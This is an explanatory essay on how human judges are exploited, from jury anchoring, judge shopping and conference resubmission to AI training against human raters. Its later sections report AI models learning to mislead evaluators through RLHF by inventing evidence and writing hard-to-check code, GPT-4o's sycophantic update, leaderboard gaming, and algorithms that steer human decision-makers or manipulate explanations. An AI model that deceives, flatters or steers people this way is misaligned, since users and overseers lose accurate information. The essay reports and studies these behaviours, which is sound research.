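But unanimity also blocks good proposals. Suppose another contract saves two shops £3,000 each and costs the third £1,000. If the partners don't know the route, each can expect to gain £1,667, so they would all accept. Once they know it, the partner who would lose vetoes the contract, unless the other two can agree on compensation. A rival supplier can therefore keep the partners from signing by truthfully telling them whose shop is on the bad route.

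## How do interested parties exploit courts, juries and review panels?

Courts let interested parties speak to the people who will decide. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask for a specific sum, argue about which questions the jury should answer and sometimes choose which judge hears the case. But the defendant has a lawyer too, and a higher court may correct the result, so a party that finds a weakness in a judge or jury can't always profit from it. Reviewers for scientific conferences also decide between people with a lot to gain, but conferences have fewer such safeguards.

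### Asking for more

In 1996, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein had 56 people act as jurors in the case of a woman who claimed that contraceptive pills had given her cancer. The evidence was always the same, but the amount she asked for varied:

| Amount requested | Average award |
|---|---|
| $100 | $990 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

Bornstein explains in *What determines how juries decide?* that the researchers chose $1 billion because they expected such an outlandish request to count against the woman suing. The mock jurors thought women who asked for more were more selfish, but still awarded them more money and were more likely to decide in their favour. A large request could be a sensible clue to a serious injury, but the jurors don't seem to have used it as one, because they didn't think these women had suffered more.

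Psychologists call this *anchoring*. People's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, much as the $16 prize raised the price people put on Slovic and Lichtenstein's $ bet.

Plaintiffs may receive less if they ask for too much. When Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler had mock jurors consider requests of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million for pain and suffering, the $15 million request led to the highest awards. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* cites this result in advising trial lawyers to aim high but not too high.

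Irrelevant numbers can sway judges too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave American federal magistrate judges the case of a man who could no longer walk after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. Sixty-six judges said how much they would award him. Another 50 first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The man's injuries were obviously worth more, so the request had no merit. But the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average from the others. A defendant could get the same reduction by filing a short request like this one, if the judge didn't penalise the lawyer for wasting the court's time.

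Even openly random numbers affect judgements. In an experiment that Birte Englich and two colleagues published in 2006, legally trained Germans threw dice to determine the sentence a prosecutor would demand for a shoplifter. The experimenters had loaded the dice. People who threw a 3 gave the shoplifter about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave her about eight. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that a street address influenced the numerical judgements of 563 judges.

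*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 experiments with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom had legal training. On average, an anchor moved people's decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with no anchor. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 0.40. At that size, the average person who has seen an anchor makes a decision further in its direction than about 66% of people who haven't. Legal professionals were slightly less susceptible than lay people (0.49 against 0.64 before correction), but the difference could be due to chance.

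### What happens to the number in a real court

Evidence from actual courts is weaker because nobody can try the same case twice with different requests. In the fatal-negligence cases that *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* analyses, courts awarded on average about 18% of what families claimed for non-financial harm. Each extra €100,000 claimed was associated with an award nearly €7,000 higher. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would families claiming more in worse cases.

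Shari Diamond and colleagues studied recordings of real civil juries deliberating in Arizona. Bystranowski and colleagues count this study as evidence of anchoring outside the laboratory. But the recordings also show jurors criticising plaintiffs' figures and accusing plaintiffs of asking for too much. Someone filling in a questionnaire alone has less occasion to do this.

Real judges and jurors also usually hear from both sides. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, tested what difference this makes by giving 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file and asking them to pass sentence. The prosecution and the defence each demanded a sentence, in one of three combinations:

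| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 90 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 114 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 90 months |

Half of the students saw the prosecution's demand first, and the other half saw the defence's first. Both demands influenced the sentences, but the order made no difference. The defence can therefore counter a high demand with a low one even if it speaks last.

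This doesn't protect every defendant. The students' answers best fitted the idea that some people follow the prosecution's demand and others the defence's. The two demands may then balance out across many cases, but an individual defendant's sentence still depends on which kind of judge he gets.

The evidence is mixed on whether naming a rival damages figure weakens the effect of the first. In experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, Bystranowski and colleagues found a smaller effect when the other side also named a figure (0.40, compared with 0.63 when it did not). In experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one, the effect was larger with a rival figure, although that difference could easily be due to chance. A defendant who denies all responsibility may also be reluctant to suggest a figure, since doing so could look like an admission.

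Legislatures sometimes cap damages, which rules out the largest awards but also gives jurors a number they can see. In a few comparisons, mentioning a cap shifted awards by almost one standard deviation. Telling the jury about a cap may therefore help the plaintiff if the cap is well above what the case is worth.

### Talking the award up

In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) tested whether jurors moderate extreme figures when they have to discuss a case and agree. They studied *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service sat on about 500 mock juries of six. Each person first judged a case alone. The jury then discussed it and tried to agree on either a sum of money or a rating of how severe the punishment should be.

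Discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, but it mostly raised sums of money. In 27% of the juries that had to agree on a sum, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favored before discussion. These juries often went well beyond their median member's preference, whereas groups in the earlier lottery experiments nearly always chose what their median member preferred.

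Sunstein and colleagues call this a *severity shift* and think it happens because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to raise the award can say, for instance, that a large company won't notice a small fine. It's harder to explain why a company that has behaved badly should pay only half as much.

Discussion also made awards less predictable. This is surprising, because combining six opinions should cancel out some of the differences between people. It would do so if juries settled on the middle of their members' figures. Suppose two juries start like this:

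| | Members' figures | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury 1 | $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Jury 2 | $100,000, $200,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000, $10 million | $250,000 | $10 million |

If both juries choose the median, they give the same award. If discussion moves them towards their highest figure, one defendant could pay ten times as much as the other because of a single juror. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore has good reason to seat such a juror, and the defendant's lawyer has equally good reason to prevent it.

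Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book on about twenty experiments with mock jurors and juries. The book concludes that jurors award punitive damages too often and that deliberation makes the awards larger and more variable. However, the mock juries had no real money at stake, and no judge would review their awards. The oil company Exxon had also funded part of the research after a jury ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2008, the justices refused to rely on the research because of this funding. The findings may still be sound, but Exxon had an obvious interest in them.

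The justices looked at real awards instead. In one large set of American jury trials, the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, but the average was 2.9 times and the standard deviation was 13.8. So most awards were modest relative to the compensation, and a few were enormous.

Higher courts mainly deal with enormous jury awards. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the Exxon case, it capped punitive damages at the amount of the compensation, about $500 million. A trial judge can also make a plaintiff choose between a smaller award and a new trial. These corrections limit what a plaintiff can win from an extreme jury, but they do little about an award that is twice as high as it should be but still looks reasonable.

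### Choosing what the judges vote on

So far the exploiter has influenced people's opinions. It is also possible to profit from how a court combines opinions that nobody has influenced.

Suppose a defendant has to pay only if he had a valid contract with the plaintiff and broke it. Three judges disagree about this:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
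| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his own view of the facts. But a majority thinks the contract was valid, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks he doesn't have to pay. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager call this the *doctrinal paradox*. Unlike the voting cycles in the previous section, it involves only two possible results and doesn't require anyone to rank options.

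The plaintiff wins if the court votes on each condition and applies the law to the answers, but loses if it votes directly on the result. Whenever a plaintiff has to prove several conditions, voting on them separately can only help him, because any majority that finds for him on the result must also accept each condition.

Voting on each condition separately can give the plaintiff a large advantage. Suppose he must meet two conditions, and each of three judges has a 60% chance of accepting each one, independently. A majority then accepts any one condition 64.8% of the time, so the plaintiff wins both votes 42% of the time. If the court votes on the result instead, each judge has only a 36% chance of finding for him, and he gets a majority 30% of the time. With three conditions, he wins 27% of the time under separate votes and 12% under a vote on the result. Judges who hear the same evidence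 tend to agree more than this, which narrows the gap.

A plaintiff who needs only one of several grounds has the opposite preference. He might claim that a manufacturer was careless and also that its product was defective, when either is enough to win. If one judge accepts only the first claim, another accepts only the second and the third accepts neither, both claims fail when the court votes on them separately. But two of the three judges think the manufacturer should pay, so the plaintiff would win a single vote on the result. He should therefore add as many plausible grounds as he can and ask for that single vote.

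Something similar can happen in criminal trials. In 1991, the US Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction even though the jurors didn't have to agree whether the killer had planned the murder or killed during a robbery.

In the same year, the outcome of a Supreme Court case, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, depended on the doctrinal paradox. A man convicted of murder had confessed to a fellow prisoner who was a paid informant. He would get a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it had made a difference at his trial. Five of the nine justices thought it was coerced, and five thought using it had mattered, but only four thought both. Justice Anthony Kennedy didn't believe the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's answer on that point and voted for a new trial, which the man got. If Kennedy had followed his own opinion on both questions, the conviction would have stood.

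Lawyers can't choose the procedure judges use to vote, but they can argue about which questions go to a jury. In American federal courts, the trial judge chooses whether jurors in a civil case answer separate questions or only say who wins. Judges can also exploit the voting procedure. If the court in the table votes on the conditions, Judge 2 can get the result he prefers by voting that the contract was invalid, even though he thinks it was valid.

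A court can protect itself by settling the procedure before anybody knows how the members will vote. Appeal judges usually vote on the result, though Kennedy's choice was an exception. Kornhauser and Sager suggested that judges should instead discuss and vote on which method to use in each case. But by then the judges may know which method produces which result, so a vote on the method can turn into a vote on the result. Nobody knows how often lawyers benefit from any of this, because jurors rarely reveal their individual views on each question.

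### Picking the judge

A plaintiff who knows that judges differ may do best by choosing which judge hears the case. *Forum Shoppers Beware* (The Federal Lawyer, 2024) distinguishes *judge shopping*, which means trying to get a particular judge, from ordinary forum shopping, which means trying to get a particular court.

American federal courts normally assign cases at random, but many court districts are split into divisions, some with only one judge. If only one of a district's twelve judges favours the plaintiff, a random draw across the district gives the plaintiff that judge one time in twelve. If that judge is the only one in a division, the plaintiff can get that judge every time by filing there.

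Patent owners chose their judge by filing in Waco, Texas, where Alan Albright was the only district judge. He encouraged them to bring their cases to him and set early trial dates, and by 2021 he was receiving nearly a quarter of all new patent suits in the country. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that two senators raised concerns about such concentrations of cases and that Chief Justice John Roberts called for a study. In 2022, the Western District of Texas began assigning patent cases filed in Waco at random across the district (Patrice, 2024), so filing there no longer guaranteed a hearing before Albright.

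Political cases caused a bigger dispute. According to a press report on Civicas, Texas and conservative activists filed dozens of challenges to the Biden administration's policies in court divisions with only one or a few judges. They often chose Amarillo, where Matthew Kacsmaryk was the only judge. In 2023, he suspended federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone nationwide. Higher courts kept the drug on the market while the case continued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. The appeal prevented most of the damage in this case, but appeals take time, and many rulings never reach the Supreme Court.

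In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, announced that courts should draw judges at random from the whole district in civil cases that seek to block or compel government action. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) describes this as a way to stop litigants from choosing judges by where they file. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that within days, after critics objected that the law leaves assignment to each district's chief judge, the Conference clarified that the policy was guidance, not an order. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, decided not to change how it assigns cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) reports that critics also complained that the policy seemed to leave out patent and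 bankruptcy cases.

Until June 2025, a single sympathetic federal judge could often block a government policy nationwide. The Supreme Court then held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who aren't part of the lawsuit, so plaintiffs now gain less from finding such a judge. They still have reason to look for one, because they can try to sue on behalf of a large class, and the ruling left open whether judges may strike down a federal regulation for everyone.

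Random assignment stops plaintiffs from choosing their judge only if they can't drop a case and file again. In 2022, lawyers challenging an Alabama law on medical treatment for transgender minors dropped their cases soon after they were assigned to a judge the lawyers didn't want, and some of the lawyers quickly filed a new one. Three federal judges later found that eleven of the lawyers had tried to get around random assignment. Courts find it harder to object when several organisations with the same aim each bring their own case. If 30% of judges are sympathetic, three separate cases have about a 66% chance of reaching at least one sympathetic judge.

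### Submitting the same paper again

Researchers can openly do what the Alabama lawyers got into trouble for. If a conference rejects a paper, its authors can send it to another one. Suppose each panel independently accepts it with a probability of 0.3. The chance that at least one of *n* panels accepts it is then 1 − 0.7^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
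| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |

This is the same calculation as for the opponent who searches for a question that a judge gets wrong. The result depends on how independent the panels are. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, have measured this twice.

In 2014, they had two separate committees review the same 166 papers:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
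|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39%. So they did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and again about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee.

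These figures suggest that trying again helps, though less than the formula implies. The second committee accepted 26% of all the papers but only 17% of those that the first had rejected. At least one committee accepted 39% of the papers, whereas about 46% would have got through if the decisions had been fully independent.

Weak papers make up a growing share of those that remain after each round of rejections, so repeated attempts succeed less often than the average acceptance rate suggests. Suppose half of all papers have a 50% chance with each panel and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 30%, but only 57% of papers succeed within three attempts, compared with 66% if every paper had a 30% chance. Even so, three attempts raise a weak paper's chance from 10% to 27%.

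Resubmitting a rejected paper is not always exploitation. Authors often improve the paper first, and a second attempt can get a good paper accepted after a careless panel rejected it. The experiments compared two committees at the same conference, with the same instructions and pool of reviewers, so panels at different conferences may disagree more.

Organisers can make repeated attempts less rewarding by passing earlier reviews on to the next panel. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for several conferences on language technology, asks authors to link a revised paper to its previous version and often sends it back to the same reviewers. But one panel's mistakes can then influence the next panel's judgement. In a 2021 experiment by Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues, inexperienced reviewers scored a paper almost one point lower out of ten if they knew that another conference had rejected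 it.

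## What happens when AI systems are trained or tested against human judges?

The developer of an AI system can collect thousands of verdicts from human judges and adjust the system after each batch, whereas a researcher who resubmits a rejected paper gets only a handful. If the judges tend to miss certain errors, the adjustments will favour those errors.

Developers of chatbots commonly use a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

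1. People rate a language model's answers, or pick the better of two.
2. Because people are slow and expensive, the developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings.
3. They adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Whether an answer is correct affects this process only if the raters notice. Suppose they approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of answers with an obvious error and 80% of answers with a hidden one. Training might then change the mix of answers like this:

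| | Raters approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Obvious error | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Hidden error | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall approval** | | **61%** | **79%** |

After training, the model gives as many wrong answers as before, but raters approve 68% of them instead of 32%. Training has shifted the model's errors toward the kinds that raters already tended to approve. The raters are no worse at judging any one kind of answer.

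In this example, correcting an obvious error raises an output's chance of approval by 70 percentage points, and hiding the error raises it by 60. Training therefore rewards correction slightly more. But if errors are much easier to hide than to correct, training will mostly produce hidden errors.

Training can produce a language model that exploits inconsistencies in raters' judgement even if the developers want correct answers and the model has no aim of deceiving anyone. The training procedure has the same effect as a strategic opponent because it reinforces whatever answers raters approve, whether or not they are correct.

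### Raters who did worse than a coin toss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small language models, far weaker than today's. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

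For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. For the programming task, they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

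| | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up wrong about a choice between two answers 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

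The human judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' outputs as the untrained models'. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But training had changed the outputs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the students had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

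The programming reward could be criticised for practically encouraging the model to pass easy tests and fail hard ones. Wen and colleagues reply that the reward matched the students' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). They also trained models on whether the outputs were actually correct. Those models did become more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than training itself.

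Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and could detect this almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, it did little better than chance. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that training has hidden by accident.

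Raters with more time or help might have done better, but a company that needs many ratings has a reason to keep each one short.

### A flattering update

The same kind of pressure caused trouble in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

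*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone who asks about a weak business plan may enjoy praise for it and learn only a year later that the praise was undeserved, which is too late to affect a rating given right after the answer.

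OpenAI didn't want this result. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written guidelines for the model's behaviour had a section against sycophancy.

The episode is limited evidence because it is a single case, the explanation comes from the company itself, and nobody measured how many people made worse decisions because of the update. It was also unusually easy to notice. Flattery on that scale annoyed people and prompted questions from journalists within days, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters did not know anything was wrong.

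### Winning a popularity contest

People's votes also decide how AI models rank. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the scores that best fit the results. On the site's scale, an AI model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. These scores cannot represent a voting cycle like the partners' over their three warehouses.

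In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap wide enough for four models from other companies or laboratories. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

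The first gap is pure luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Fresh votes after a model's release would gradually remove this advantage, but private testing would still let a company find out which version voters like best. The total effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one summary of their simulation, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their detailed description.

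Companies can also learn from the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from questions like those asked on the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

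Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing their model less often than others. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses during development, and that some of the problems may have grown out of a series of small concessions by the organisers. Giving every company the same access would make the contest fairer but would not make the winning scores more accurate.

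*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than these findings, arguing that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well it does long and consequential work. The votes alone can't show whether this is true, because a model can win them by persuading people or by being right.

### Persuading people and misleading them

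The best evidence on persuasion itself comes from a contest between AI systems and people who argue for a living or a hobby. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, someone rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

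| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and looking at what it would have written in their place. They improved, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

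The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

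None of this shows that the AI made people judge wrongly. Opinions on a policy proposal can't be checked against a known answer, and giving 21p more to charity isn't a mistake. Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument has been persuaded but not exploited. To show that a persuader has misled people, a researcher has to ask questions with known answers and count how often people get them wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

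Hackenburg and colleagues found that people hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were false. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as true ones. The researchers didn't vary accuracy experimentally, so these are only associations, but they suggest that a persuader with no regard for the truth would be at little disadvantage. That should worry anybody who relies on human judges.

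### One adviser or two

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. Each system can point out what is wrong with the other's case, as lawyers do in court. The hope is that it's harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so that a judge can recognise the right answer even if they couldn't have found it alone.

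Trials usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, made this comparison using claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made masks block particles less well than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, they chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. Each judge said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning one adviser (in consultancy) or two (in debate), and then answered again. The advisers were all copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. There were 448 sessions of each type.

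Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about where it was, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the consultancy figure is an average over advisers who argued for the truth and advisers who argued against it. Separating them, using the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, gives a very different picture:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
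| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

Persuasion by the same AI model made similar people much more accurate or much less accurate, depending on which side the model had to argue. About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when an adviser argued against it.

Compared with a single adviser, debate makes the judge somewhat less accurate if that adviser would have been honest, and much more accurate if it would have been dishonest. At these rates, a single adviser would beat debate if it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. But an opponent who controls the only adviser will have it argue for the truth only when that suits him.

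Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made the mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and the sceptics 5 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped the mainstream judges most, based on a comparison with consultancy. Those judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate, compared with 4.7 points for the sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

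Judges remained overconfident even after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, so even after debate they were only slightly better calibrated than someone who always says 50%.

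Other trials with human judges have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues review several of them in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). By their account, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates may not make judges more accurate when they can't see all the relevant information. A year later, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't read in full, and found that debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy.

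In their own experiment, Carro and colleagues studied the debaters. Most trials assign one AI system to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. But if a system would have given the wrong answer anyway, it may defend that answer just as well as its opponent defends the truth. Carro and colleagues therefore asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions several times, in different words, and counted a consistent answer as the model's prior belief. That left 145 questions for the debates.

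The models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, which is encouraging for debate as long as those beliefs are mostly true. But when they could choose a side and had a description of a judge who leaned the other way, they tended to pick the judge's side. And when a separate AI model compared their arguments directly, it rated the arguments that went against the debating models' prior beliefs as better. The model that replied second had a significant advantage, unlike in the German sentencing experiment, where it made no difference whether the prosecution or the defence went first. Because all the judges were AI models and the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether debate would have led a person to the truth.

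### A judge who expects to be steered

Debate gives the judge a second source of information. A judge with only one adviser can still change how he responds to its advice. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) work out mathematically how much difference that makes.

Xu and Dean begin with a loan manager who underrates high probabilities according to a fixed rule: he acts on the square root of the reported odds. When an algorithm reports that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, he acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, or 67%. An algorithm designed to account for this can report 94%, or 16 to 1, so that he acts on 80%. If its designer wanted him to act on 90%, it could report 99%. Xu and Dean call this *full control*, and it is possible whenever some report would lead the human judge to the desired decision.

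The algorithm can learn the manager's rule from his decisions, even during a period when it reports only the truth. In this example, varied cases are enough if they include two applicants who look alike to him but receive different scores.

People seem fairly easy to steer through the explanations an AI system gives. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin trained a neural network to predict how people respond to an AI system's recommendation and its explanation. They then used the network to rewrite the explanations, which showed how much each fact about a case counted toward the recommendation, but left the recommendations unchanged. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and Li and Yin designed the explanations to make these predictions harsher for black defendants and more lenient for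 white ones. Across the tasks, such explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing odd. When Li and Yin used the same method to try to improve people's decisions, it succeeded in most tasks.

A judge who expects to be steered is harder to control but also learns less. Suppose the right loan for an applicant is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £10,000, and only the algorithm has the figure. The algorithm is designed to keep the squared difference between the actual loan and the right loan small. The manager also wants to keep the squared difference from a target small, but the manager's target is £1,000 above the right loan. If the manager always adds £1,000 to the recommendation, the algorithm can recommend £1,000 too little and get the right loan made in nearly every case.

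A manager who notices this will add another £1,000, the algorithm will recommend even less, and exact recommendations soon become useless. Building on a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, Xu and Dean show that in equilibrium the algorithm can convey only a range. With these numbers, it can credibly indicate only whether the right loan is above or below £7,000. The manager then lends £9,500 if it is above and £4,500 if it is below. For an applicant who should get exactly £7,000, both amounts are £2,500 off, so the algorithm gains nothing by giving the wrong range.

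If the manager wants to lend £4,000 more than the right amount, the algorithm can't credibly tell him anything, and he lends everyone £9,000. The table shows how far he typically ends up from the loan he wanted to make (the root-mean-square distance, to the nearest £100):

| The manager wants to lend | If he follows a fixed rule | If he expects to be steered |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 more than the right amount | £1,000 | £1,800 |
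| £4,000 more than the right amount | £3,400 | £2,900 |

When the algorithm's objective is close to the manager's, he does better by his own standards if he lets it steer him, because by being suspicious he loses more in useful information than he gains by avoiding manipulation. Suspicion helps him only when the two objectives are far apart.

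## What makes human judges harder to exploit?

Xu and Dean's loan manager could resist being steered only by giving up useful information. Other protections change the conditions in which a judge reasons without changing how he reasons.

### Rules that others can see

Someone who follows one rule in many situations is predictable, which sounds like a weakness. Heller and Winter show that it can be an advantage if others can see the rule. The payoffs below come from one of their examples, with an invented story. A supplier can fill an order honestly or take one of two shortcuts. Half of all orders suit the first shortcut and half suit the second. The customer either trusts the supplier or takes costly precautions. Each cell gives the supplier's payoff first and the customer's second:

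| | Customer trusts | Customer takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Shortcut that suits the order** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Shortcut that doesn't** | 7, 0 | −2, 1 |

A supplier can gain by visibly giving up information that he would otherwise use against his customer. If he looks at each order, he does best by taking the shortcut that suits it, whatever the customer does. The customer knows this and takes precautions, so both get 1. If he visibly treats all orders alike, without checking which kind he has, a shortcut suits only half of them. It then earns him an average of 8.5 if the customer trusts him and −0.5 if not, while honest work earns him 9 if the customer trusts him and 0 if not. He therefore works honestly, the customer trusts him, and both get 9.

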